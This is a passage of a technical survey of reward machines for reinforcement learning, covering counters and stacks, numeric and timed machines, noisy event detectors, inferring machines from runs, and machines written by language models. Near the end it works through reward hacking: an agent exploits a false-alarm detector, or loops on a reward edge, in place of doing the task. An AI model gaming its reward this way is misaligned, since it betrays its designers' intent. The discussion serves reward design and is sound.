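| One treasure, 20 × 20 | learned | failed | failed | failed |
| Several treasures, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 | learned | failed | not tested | not tested |

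The counting automaton's failures in the mazes are weak evidence of how well such agents learn. To store a path, the automaton encodes it as a number in base 4 and adds up to 3 · 4ⁱ at step i, 4 at a time. At step 10 that can take 786,432 additions. Episodes were limited in real time as well as in steps, and the researchers believe that the arithmetic used up the time. The counterfactual agent also had to make an update for every combination of counter values.

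LetterEnv is a fairer test because its stack contains only one kind of symbol and is as easy to manage as a counter. The whole-stack agent and the Q-learning agent with a counter saw the same information and performed similarly. The top-symbol agent saw only whether the stack was empty, which is the zero-test. So its advantage comes from hiding the count rather than from using a stack. A designer could also give an agent with a counting automaton only this bit, but the comparison did not include such an agent.

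DeliverWorld tests whether agents can handle longer tasks than those they trained on. The environment is a 20 × 20 grid that can contain several places of each type. At the start, an event specifies a sequence of location types, such as a shopping mall and then a clothing store, and the agent has to deliver a package to each in turn. Varricchione and colleagues compared Q-learning with a hierarchical learner adapted from HRM, whose options have access to only the top symbol of the stack.

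With eight deliveries in both training and testing, three agents learned to complete the task consistently: the Q-learning agent that saw the top stack symbol, and the hierarchical agents whose high-level policy saw one or two symbols. The hierarchical agent that saw two symbols learned fastest, probably because it could choose the mall closest to the clothing store it had to visit next. The Q-learning agent that saw the whole stack stayed at the lowest possible score.

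In the other test, agents trained on four deliveries and then had to make eight. Only the hierarchical agents, which saw the top one or two stack symbols, learned to do this consistently. Q-learning agents with the same views improved but did not succeed consistently. This kind of transfer is possible because the top symbol looks the same whether three or seven deliveries remain below it. Varricchione and colleagues did not test an agent that saw the whole stack, which would have met stacks of eight symbols for the first time.

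The last experiment used a water world with continuous positions. The agent first touches eight balls numbered 2 to 9, in any order, and the machine puts a 0 on the stack for each even ball and a 1 for each odd one. To empty the stack, the agent then has to touch a ball marked 0 or 1 that matches the top symbol, eight times in a row. All agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training neural-network policies. One agent saw the machine state and the top symbol. Two others saw neither, but one of these had a recurrent network that could learn its own memory.

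On a 17 × 17 map, the agent with the machine succeeded almost from the start, apart from a small dip early in training. The recurrent agent improved a lot but remained erratic, and the agent without memory improved only near the end. On a 20 × 20 map, only the agent with the machine learned the task, and it succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode.

This shows the value of supplying a memory rather than making a network learn one, but not that the memory has to be a stack. Four of the eight balls are even and four are odd, which limits the possible sequences, so an ordinary reward machine with 431 states could specify the same task. An agent with that machine would do as well if its policy received only the identity of the next ball.

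### Capped episodes and infinite products

All these experiments used episodes of limited length, in which a finite machine can express any reward that depends on events. This is a strong objection to counters but a weak one to stacks. If N is at most 10, the LetterEnv task takes 21 non-terminal states, eleven to count the As from 0 to 10 and ten to count the remaining Cs. A short program can generate this machine, and one for N up to 1,000 has only about 2,000 states. The maze with paths of up to 10 steps takes about 1.75 million states, which makes a finite machine possible only in theory. Every path requires a different way back, and each additional step multiplies the number of states by four.

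Without a limit on episode length, the product MDP is infinite. Varricchione and colleagues point out that the rewards stay bounded however large the stack grows, so with discounting, value iteration still converges to the optimal values. But a table can't hold infinitely many entries, and Donnelly and colleagues note that the convergence guarantees for tabular learners no longer apply.

In *Recursive Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) study environments made of several MDPs that can call one another, with a stack for the pending calls. They prove that without discounting, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy has an expected total reward above a given threshold, even if every policy ends after a finite expected number of steps. An algorithm can still approximate the best value with discounting or with suitable bounds on how long runs last and how the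 stack shrinks.

Hahn and colleagues also suggested context-free reward machines three years before the pushdown version, but only in a paragraph. Their example is a robot that has to reach a target without running out of power. Each step at a charging station adds one unit, and each action uses one, so the height of the stack can represent the charge. But a real battery has a maximum charge, so a finite machine is enough, with about 100 states for a capacity of 100 units.

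In a capped episode, therefore, counters and stacks mostly offer a short description that works for every length. They also make it easy to decide what the policy should see, because the top symbol or the zero-test is an obvious summary of a large memory. The learner gains little unless the designer uses that summary, since a policy that sees the whole memory has as many situations to learn about as it would with the finite machine.

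### Numbers, clocks and stored values

Other extensions let the machine use numbers, though most give it no more memory than a finite machine has. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) uses the distance to the next target, which the environment provides at every step. One version gives the negative distance as the reward after each action. The other gives a small reward whenever the distance decreases and a larger one on arrival. Agents learned significantly faster with either version than with ordinary reward machines on a grid without obstacles, where moving closer is always progress.

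The second version can fail if two suitable targets are in opposite corners and every move brings the agent closer to one of them. The agent can then collect the small reward r forever by walking back and forth, for a return of r/(1 − γ). The shortest path is best only if r < R(1 − γ), so with R = 1 and γ = 0.9, r must be below 0.1.

In 2025, the same group used numbers to describe tasks whose many parts can be done in any order. In one example, an agent delivers boxes to a station one at a time. A numeric machine with two non-terminal states and a variable for the number of boxes left describes the task for any number of boxes. The variable must be bounded and can only decrease, so the machine has a finite equivalent. An agent cannot learn from this compact machine directly, because the same machine state recurs for every box and the agent would keep overwriting what it has learned. A program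 therefore expands it into an ordinary machine, which again has 2ᴺ states for N boxes.

Levina and colleagues reduce the learning problem by labeling each state with the boxes that remain and merging states with the same label and the same distance from the start. They then split each state where the agent has a choice into one state per box. Their algorithm learns a policy for reaching each box and one for reaching the station, and estimates how many steps the rest of the task will take from each split state. In an example with two boxes, the estimates are 12 steps if the agent fetches box 1 first and 10 if it fetches box 2 first, so it starts with box 2. Unlike HRM, the method is meant to keep the guarantee of an optimal policy in the tabular case. The number of sets of remaining boxes still grows exponentially with the number of boxes, but the algorithm stores only a few estimates for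 each set instead of a full Q-table.

Donnelly and colleagues go beyond finite memory by writing tasks in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which was designed for checking the behaviour of running programs and can store values in variables for later use. In their version of LetterEnv, the A cell displays a number between 1 and 10, and the agent later has to visit D that many times. They compared their method with a counting automaton defined only for numbers up to 3. For those numbers, their agent learned faster than Q-learning with the automaton but slower than the counterfactual version of that method. Above 3, the automaton failed because it had no events for the larger numbers, while the RML agent learned every value. Adding the missing events would have fixed the automaton for this range, but a variable covers any number without a new event.

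They also claim that counting automata are clumsy at comparing a count with a threshold. Suppose the agent should visit C if it saw fewer than M As before B, and D otherwise. They argue that the automaton needs about M states or M counters because it can only test for zero, whereas an RML description has constant length. But Bester and colleagues' definition allows a shorter solution. The automaton can add M to its counter in one silent transition at the start, then subtract 1 for each A until the counter reaches zero. When B appears, the counter is zero exactly if the agent saw at least M As. One counter and a fixed number of states are therefore enough for any M.

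A task can also depend on time. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes timed reward machines, which have clocks that run while the agent acts or waits. An edge can apply only when a clock is at most 14, for example, and it can reset clocks. The agent chooses how long to wait before each action. In the paper's example, a taxi earns more for driving slowly but has to pick up its passenger by time 14.

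If time passes in whole units, the product MDP stays finite, because all clock values above the largest number on any edge have the same effect. In the taxi example, each clock needs 16 values, 0 to 14 and "more than 14", so two clocks multiply the number of machine states by at most 256. If time is continuous, a clock can take infinitely many values, so Roy and colleagues either divide time into small units or let the agent choose only waiting times very close to whole numbers. The second option makes sense because the shortest wait that satisfies a rule such as "wait more than 1" is just over 1. This option often gave better returns in tasks with long waits. Relabelling experiences with other clock values, as CRM does with machine states, consistently raised the returns.

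## Where the events and the machine come from

So far we have assumed that the labelling function reports the right events and that the machine describes the task its designer had in mind. Outside a gridworld, somebody has to build both. The events may come from a camera or sensor that sometimes errs, and the machine may be learned from recorded runs or written by a language model from an instruction.

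### One false event

A reward machine keeps track of past events, including falsely detected ones. Suppose a detector reports coffee where there is none. The machine moves from u₀ (no coffee yet) to u₁ (has coffee), and since no edge leads back, the error lasts until the run ends. The agent then acts as if it had coffee and walks to the office without any.

Take a detector that wrongly reports coffee on 5% of steps, independently at each step, and an agent that spends 20 steps looking for the coffee machine:

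| Steps so far | Chance that the machine is wrongly in u₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

On average, the detector is wrong on one of the 20 steps, but the machine is in the wrong state for 7.8 of them. To keep the risk of ending in the wrong state below 5%, the error rate per step would have to be below about 0.26%, or about 0.01% for runs of 500 steps.

A missed event does less harm in this task. If the detector misses the coffee, the reward machine stays in u₀, and an agent that sees its state can step onto the coffee machine again. A false report of a broken decoration does the most harm because it ends the run.

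What the agent learns from such a run depends on where its reward comes from. If the environment rewards real deliveries, the agent gets 0 at the office even though the machine specifies 1. If the machine computes the reward from the same faulty events, the agent gets 1 for arriving empty-handed.

Rare events make matters worse, because most of the agent's steps are opportunities for a false alarm. Parac and colleagues give an example with a sensor that is right 99% of the time, both where there is coffee and where there is none. Two of the 108 cells in the office have coffee, so the probability that an alarm is genuine is

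0.99 · 2 / (0.99 · 2 + 0.01 · 106) = 0.65.

With a sensor that is right 95% of the time, the same formula gives 0.26, so three alarms in four are false.

### A belief over machine states

In 2024, Li, Chen, Klassen and others compared several ways to use a known machine with uncertain events. Parac and colleagues summarise them:

- Thresholding treats every event with a probability above 0.5 as having happened.
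- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state.
- A recurrent policy ignores the events and learns its own memory.
- A recurrent network learns to estimate the machine state, which requires correct events during training.

Parac and colleagues use the second method. At each step, the belief in a machine state u′ is the total probability of all the ways to get there:

bₜ₊₁(u′) = Σ bₜ(u) · P(L), over all u and L with δᵤ(u, L) = u′

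Here P(L) is the probability that exactly the events in L happened. Suppose the agent is almost certain it has no coffee when the coffee alarm goes off. Its belief becomes 0.35 for "no coffee yet" and 0.65 for "has coffee". The policy network receives these numbers along with the agent's position, so it can learn to behave differently when the belief is split.

The reward also has to be defined for beliefs. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, the agent receives the increase in its belief that it has succeeded, minus the increase in its belief that it has failed. A step that raises its belief in success from 0.1 to 0.7 without changing its belief in failure gives a reward of 0.6.

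The update has a known flaw, because it treats every reading as new evidence. If the agent stays at the coffee machine for two more steps and the sensor gives the same reading each time, its belief in "has coffee" rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. But if the sensor misreads that cell, the extra readings add no information. Training a recurrent network avoids this flaw but requires someone to supply the correct events. Parac and colleagues left the flaw in place and report that it had little effect in their experiments.

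Thresholding is simpler than keeping a belief, but it is brittle because it needs a well-chosen threshold, which the belief does not. In one test, every alarm was right with probability 0.8. All the alarms passed a threshold of 0.7, and the agent learned the coffee errand well. With a threshold of 0.9, no alarm passed, so the machine never changed state.

### Formulas over the raw observation

A designer can avoid separate detectors if the observation already contains the relevant facts. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* puts a formula on each edge that the machine evaluates directly on the environment state. In the paper's version of the office, the state is a pair of coordinates, and a guard for a room could be

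x ≥ 2 and x < 3 and y ≥ 4 and y < 6.

If the new state satisfies the guard, the machine follows the edge and gives the edge's reward. Two guards on edges leaving the same machine state may be true at once only if they lead to the same next state, and some guard must be true for every possible observation.

In the running example, the agent earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for visiting the left inner office, then the right one, and then returning to its starting point. An ordinary machine needs an event for each place, while a symbolic machine needs three boxes of coordinates and works with an unmodified environment that outputs only states and rewards.

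If the user supplies the symbolic machine, the learning algorithm is the same as QRM except that it evaluates guards instead of looking up events, and the convergence proof still applies. The paper also gives a version that infers the machine. For this version, the user supplies either a list of possible guards or only a template, such as "a box", in which case a constraint solver chooses the bounds.

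With templates, the solver has to make sure that no two guards overlap, and checking this for every possible observation would be slow. The paper instead makes each guard require that the observation lie in its own box and in no other box, so two guards can never be true together.

The bounds depend on which points the agent has visited. If it got the reward at x = 2.4 and x = 2.9 but not at 1.8 or 3.3, any lower bound above 1.8 and up to 2.4 fits. When a later run contradicts the chosen bound, the solver chooses a new one. If the user supplies a sufficient list of guards and every possible sequence of states occurs infinitely often, the inferred machine almost surely eventually gives the right rewards on every possible run. The versions that use neural networks have no such guarantee.

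The paper reports that its methods beat learners that don't use a reward machine and match existing reward-machine methods, in both discrete and continuous settings. But coordinates are an easier case than images. A box over a 64 × 64 grey image has 8,192 bounds, two per pixel, and no such box is likely to correspond to the event "coffee".

### The smallest machine that fits the runs

Inferring a machine from recorded runs does not require formulas. If the learner sees the events and the reward at each step, it can look for the smallest reward machine that reproduces all of them. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* turned this search into a problem for a constraint solver. For a machine with n states, the solver has to choose:

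- for each state and each set of events, which state comes next,
- for each state and each set of events, which reward the machine gives, and
- for each beginning of a recorded run, which state the machine is in.

The constraints require the machine to start in its initial state, have exactly one next state for each combination of state and input, follow its transitions, and give the recorded rewards. The program starts with one state (n = 1) and adds another whenever the solver proves that no solution exists, so the first solution has as few states as possible.

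Suppose the learner has recorded two runs. In the first, the agent reached the office and got a reward of 0. In the second, it got coffee for a reward of 0 and then reached the office for a reward of 1. A one-state machine would have to give both 0 and 1 for reaching the office, so none fits. In a two-state machine, getting coffee must lead from the first state to the second, and reaching the office must give a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The runs do not determine which state follows an office visit without coffee, a second coffee, or a delivery. Each of these can lead to either state, so eight different sets of transitions fit.

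More runs narrow the choice:

| New run | Rewards | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| office, office | 0, 0 | An office visit without coffee changes nothing |
| coffee, coffee, office | 0, 0, 1 | A second coffee changes nothing |
| coffee, office, office | 0, 1, 0 | A delivery uses up the coffee |
| coffee, office, coffee, office | 0, 1, 0, 0 | No two-state machine fits |

After the first three new runs, only one machine with two states is left, and it rewards every delivery. The last run shows that only the first delivery earns a reward, so the machine needs a third state. The solver's answer can therefore be wrong even when it is unique.

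In practice, learning the machine alternates with learning the policy. The agent starts training with a one-state machine as its guess. When a run contradicts the current machine, the program adds that run to its list of counterexamples, infers a new machine and restarts training.

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, whose cookie example appeared earlier, used a different measure in the first version of their work in 2019. Their machines have to help the agent predict what it cannot see, so matching the rewards is not enough. For each combination of machine state and current events, they collect the sets of events that ever came next, then search for a machine, up to a maximum size, that keeps these collections small. With a one-state machine, the step from the hallway into the blue room sometimes leads to a cookie and sometimes doesn't, but with a machine whose state records that the cookie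 must be in the blue room, it always does.

### When several machines fit equally well

A learner can determine the reward completely from runs if it knows an upper limit on the machine's number of states. As shown earlier, if two machines with at most n states each ever give different rewards, they do so within n² steps. With a limit of three states and the three kinds of letter in the coffee errand, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences of nine steps. Once the learner knows the rewards for all of them, every machine with at most three states that fits those rewards gives the right rewards on sequences of any length, and the smallest such machine is unique apart from the names of its states.

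If the environment never produces some of these sequences, the smallest machine can leave out a step, as with the robot's chain of letters. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, so the inferred machine has no coffee edge. In a building with a second door, the same machine would also reward an agent without coffee. As a remedy, they discuss adding examples of sequences that the environment cannot produce and the machine should not accept, but somebody has to decide how long those sequences may be.

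*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* describes a program that infers a reward machine from an expert's behaviour, without observing rewards, events or machine states. The program is given the environment's transition probabilities, a limit on the number of machine states, and how the expert would act after any history of environment states up to a certain length. The expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for spreading probability over its actions, which makes its optimal policy unique.

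If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. The program collects such pairs of histories and uses a solver to find a labelling function and a set of transitions under which the two histories in every pair lead to different states. A separate step, for which earlier methods exist, then finds the rewards.

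The paper proves that histories longer than S · u² steps add no information, where S is the number of environment states and u is the limit on machine states. For a 4 × 4 grid and a patrol with four machine states, this gives 256 steps. In the experiments, histories of nine steps were enough. They left 36 solutions for the patrol, all the same machine with its states and events named differently. There are six ways to name the three states after the first, and six ways to name the three other events.

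These solutions differ only in names, though the names matter to a person. The program can find that four groups of cells play different parts in a cycle, but not that one of them is the mail room.

Histories of nine steps gave about 414 million informative pairs, which took up 25 gigabytes. The paper's active method starts with shorter histories, generates many candidate machines, and looks for pairs of longer histories that split the candidates roughly in half. It then asks how the expert would act after those histories. On the patrol, with 200 sampled candidates, it had found the right machine in 96.6% of trials by histories of 13 steps. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average. The active method stored about 292,000 pairs and took half the time.

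The method can recover only what shows in the expert's behaviour, so it may not distinguish the four-state and eight-state patrols compared earlier. The experiments also used small grids and exact knowledge of the expert's action probabilities, which nobody would have for a real robot.

### Noise in the recorded runs

Exact matching works poorly when recorded rewards are noisy, because an ordinary machine always gives the same reward for the same sequence of events. If each sequence of events occurs only once, a machine that fits may exist, but it needs extra states to reproduce the noise.

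*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* replaces the number on each edge of the machine with a probability distribution. The user supplies a bound ε on the noise, and a recorded reward fits an edge if it lies within ε of that edge's average. The solver's constraints are otherwise unchanged.

The miner from earlier earns about 1 for gold and about 1.1 for platinum. If ε is 0.1, a single average fits both ores until two rewards differ by more than 0.2, for example 0.93 for gold and 1.16 for platinum. Until then, the smallest machine treats the ores alike, and after that it gains a state. The tolerance also lets averages be far from the true rewards. If ε is 45 because another edge is very noisy, an edge whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 could have any average from −44 to 45. After solving for the structure, the algorithm therefore resets each average to the midpoint of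 the highest and lowest rewards recorded on that edge.

When the program can make the current machine fit a counterexample by shifting the machine's averages, it leaves the structure unchanged. The paper proves that the algorithm converges to a machine with the right expected rewards, provided that the noise on one edge never completely hides a different average on another. This condition fails, for example, if rewards are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 on one edge and between 0 and 1 on another, because one tolerance band covers both.

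In the mining experiment, the algorithm reached an optimal policy faster than a version that repeats each contradicting run 20 times and averages the rewards. The exact method timed out while trying larger and larger machines. In a farming task, the averaging version got stuck, because the same run almost never happens twice. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

Noisy events need another approach, because the solver no longer has a reliable record of what happened in a run. Parac and colleagues sample ten versions of each recorded run, including each event at random with its estimated probability. Each version becomes an example, and versions sampled more often get more weight. A logic-based learning program then looks for the machine that minimizes the sum of the machine's length and the weights of the examples it does not fit. This lets the program ignore an odd run instead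 of adding a state for it.

The program infers a new machine only when the beliefs at the end of recent runs have, on average, differed too much from how those runs ended. This assumes the agent always knows whether a run has succeeded or failed.

They tested the method on three office tasks and three tasks in the water world. In the main experiments, only the detectors for the first required event were noisy, and their alarms were right with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. The agent with a learned machine did about as well as one with a hand-written machine, but took longer because it had to find the machine first. The exception was the task of visiting A, B, C and D in order, where performance fell at 0.8 because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that treats its detectors as always correct worked on the office tasks without noise but did worse when noise was added. A recurrent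 network without a machine never solved an office task consistently.

With alarms that were right 80% of the time, agents learned tasks with sequences of up to three locations, began to fail at four and mostly failed at five. Five such alarms are all correct only 33% of the time, so the alarms match the actual task in few of the successful runs.

With noisy detectors, the machine that describes the task correctly is not always the best one to train with. In one test where the coffee, office and decoration detectors were all noisy, the learned machine worked better than the correct, hand-written one. At each step, the correct machine shifted a little belief towards "delivered", and the program ended the run once half the belief was in a final state. The learned machine accumulated this false belief more slowly.

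A program that trades errors against length may never settle on one machine. Suppose a task is complete when the agent reaches A or B, an extra edge adds a penalty of 6, and the examples have a total weight of 10. If A and B are about equally common, ignoring one adds a penalty of only about 5, so the program never accepts both. It can switch forever between a machine for A and a machine for B as the balance of examples shifts. Parac and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the hundredth switch in their example would take about 500 million new runs.

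### Machines written by language models

Writing a reward machine by hand is laborious, so several groups have used large pretrained models to help. In *ARM-FM*, such a model turns a written task description and an image of the environment into a reward machine. It also writes the labelling function as a program, based on the environment's source code. This avoids noise, but few real environments come with source code. Li and colleagues' method needs no source code, but people have to label the runs from which it learns to recognise events.

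*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses one model to produce both the events and the machines. The model first reads all the task descriptions for an environment and a description of the environment's physical rules, and lists the events it needs. It then writes a machine for each task. Finally, it looks at images from recorded runs and marks the steps at which each event is true.

The model wrote machines for twelve tasks, ten times each. In 114 of the 120 attempts, its machine gave the same results as an expert's on every sequence, and the other six machines were malformed. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 were correct. A program can detect a malformed machine and have the model write another, but a well-formed machine for the wrong task would be harder to notice. The instructions were unusually precise, however. One of them, "Go to a red triangle, then a green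 triangle, then a blue triangle", is nearly a reward machine already.

The policies in the main experiments trained with the expert's machines, so their success rates measure the detector and the learning method but not the whole process from instruction to behaviour. The table compares three ways of tracking the machine state with the best of three methods that don't use a machine. Those methods imitate the recorded behaviour, or use the model to judge the agent's progress or success on the whole task.

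| Task | Trust every label | Belief | Perfect labels | Best without a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: three triangles in order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Robot arm: open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Robot arm: close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Robot arm: cube into drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 3D room: three balls in order, never a box | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
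| 3D room: ball, box, ball | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.44 |

The belief made a difference only for the robot arm, where the model's labels were less reliable. On "close both and lock them", even using the belief worked far less well than having perfect labels. Only this task requires recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, which the model was worst at. In the 3D room with the forbidden boxes, perfect labels barely helped, so the difficulty there is learning the policy.

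The belief update is also stricter than the one described above because it accounts for which events are possible in each machine state. A locked drawer cannot be open, so a false report of an open drawer shifts no belief, whereas independent updating would shift much of it. On two grid tasks where added errors made each label wrong with probability 0.02, using the belief gave success rates of 0.79 and 0.85, while trusting every label gave 0.55 and 0.70. Without the added errors, both methods had success rates of at least 0.95. The update needs the detector's false-alarm and miss rates for each event, which Parac and Ardon estimate from a small set of runs with correct labels, so someone still has to label some data.

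A separate test shows why the machine helps the model. Parac and Ardon gave the model shuffled images from runs of the task "reach a triangle, then a circle" and asked it to estimate progress. A score of 1 means the estimates put the images in the right order. The model scored 0.54, because an image of the agent near a circle doesn't show whether it has already reached a triangle. The score rose to 0.88 when they coloured the visited objects yellow, and to 0.99 when they split each run at the moment the agent reached the triangle, as a machine state does.

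### What a readable reward does for its designer

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* warns that hand-written machines are prone to errors that lead to unintended behaviour. Some of these errors are easier to find in a reward machine than in ordinary code, because a designer can run the machine on recorded events, compare two versions with the equivalence check described earlier, and list every edge that gives a reward.

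A program can also list every loop in a reward machine that yields reward. Suppose a designer adds a small reward for getting coffee, and an edge from "has coffee" back to the start that the agent follows when it puts the cup down. As with the reward split between the coffee machine and the office, the agent may then collect more reward by repeatedly picking up the cup than by delivering it. The program can find this loop from the machine alone, but whether looping yields more than delivering depends on the distance to the office, which is not in the machine.

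A reward machine does not protect against harm that no event represents. If the agent spills the coffee on a carpet on its way to the office, and there is no event for spilling, the machine still gives the usual reward of 1. Inferring the machine from recorded rewards does not help, because a machine that reproduces those rewards also leaves out any harm they left out.

A correct machine can still reward the wrong behaviour if the detector is faulty. Suppose the coffee detector raises a false alarm on 5% of steps, the office detector never errs, and the agent's reward comes from the machine. An agent next to the office can keep walking into a wall until a false alarm moves the machine to "has coffee", and then step inside. Its expected return is 0.05 · 0.9 / (1 − 0.95 · 0.9) = 0.31. Actually fetching and delivering the coffee in 13 steps returns 0.28, ignoring false alarms on the way. Q-learning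 would therefore learn to wait, and more training would only reinforce this. Rewarding the agent for real deliveries instead removes the incentive, but then somebody has to recognise a real delivery.

In the experiments above, by contrast, errors misled agents that had not learned to seek them out. One such error came from the extra reward that Parac and Ardon add for getting closer to the next event. They estimate progress towards "red and a triangle" by taking the lower of the estimates for "red" and for "triangle", so an agent standing between a red circle and a blue triangle scores high on both, however far away the red triangle is. They attribute occasional misleading rewards on two of their grid tasks to this kind of overestimate. The extra reward did not speed up learning on those tasks.
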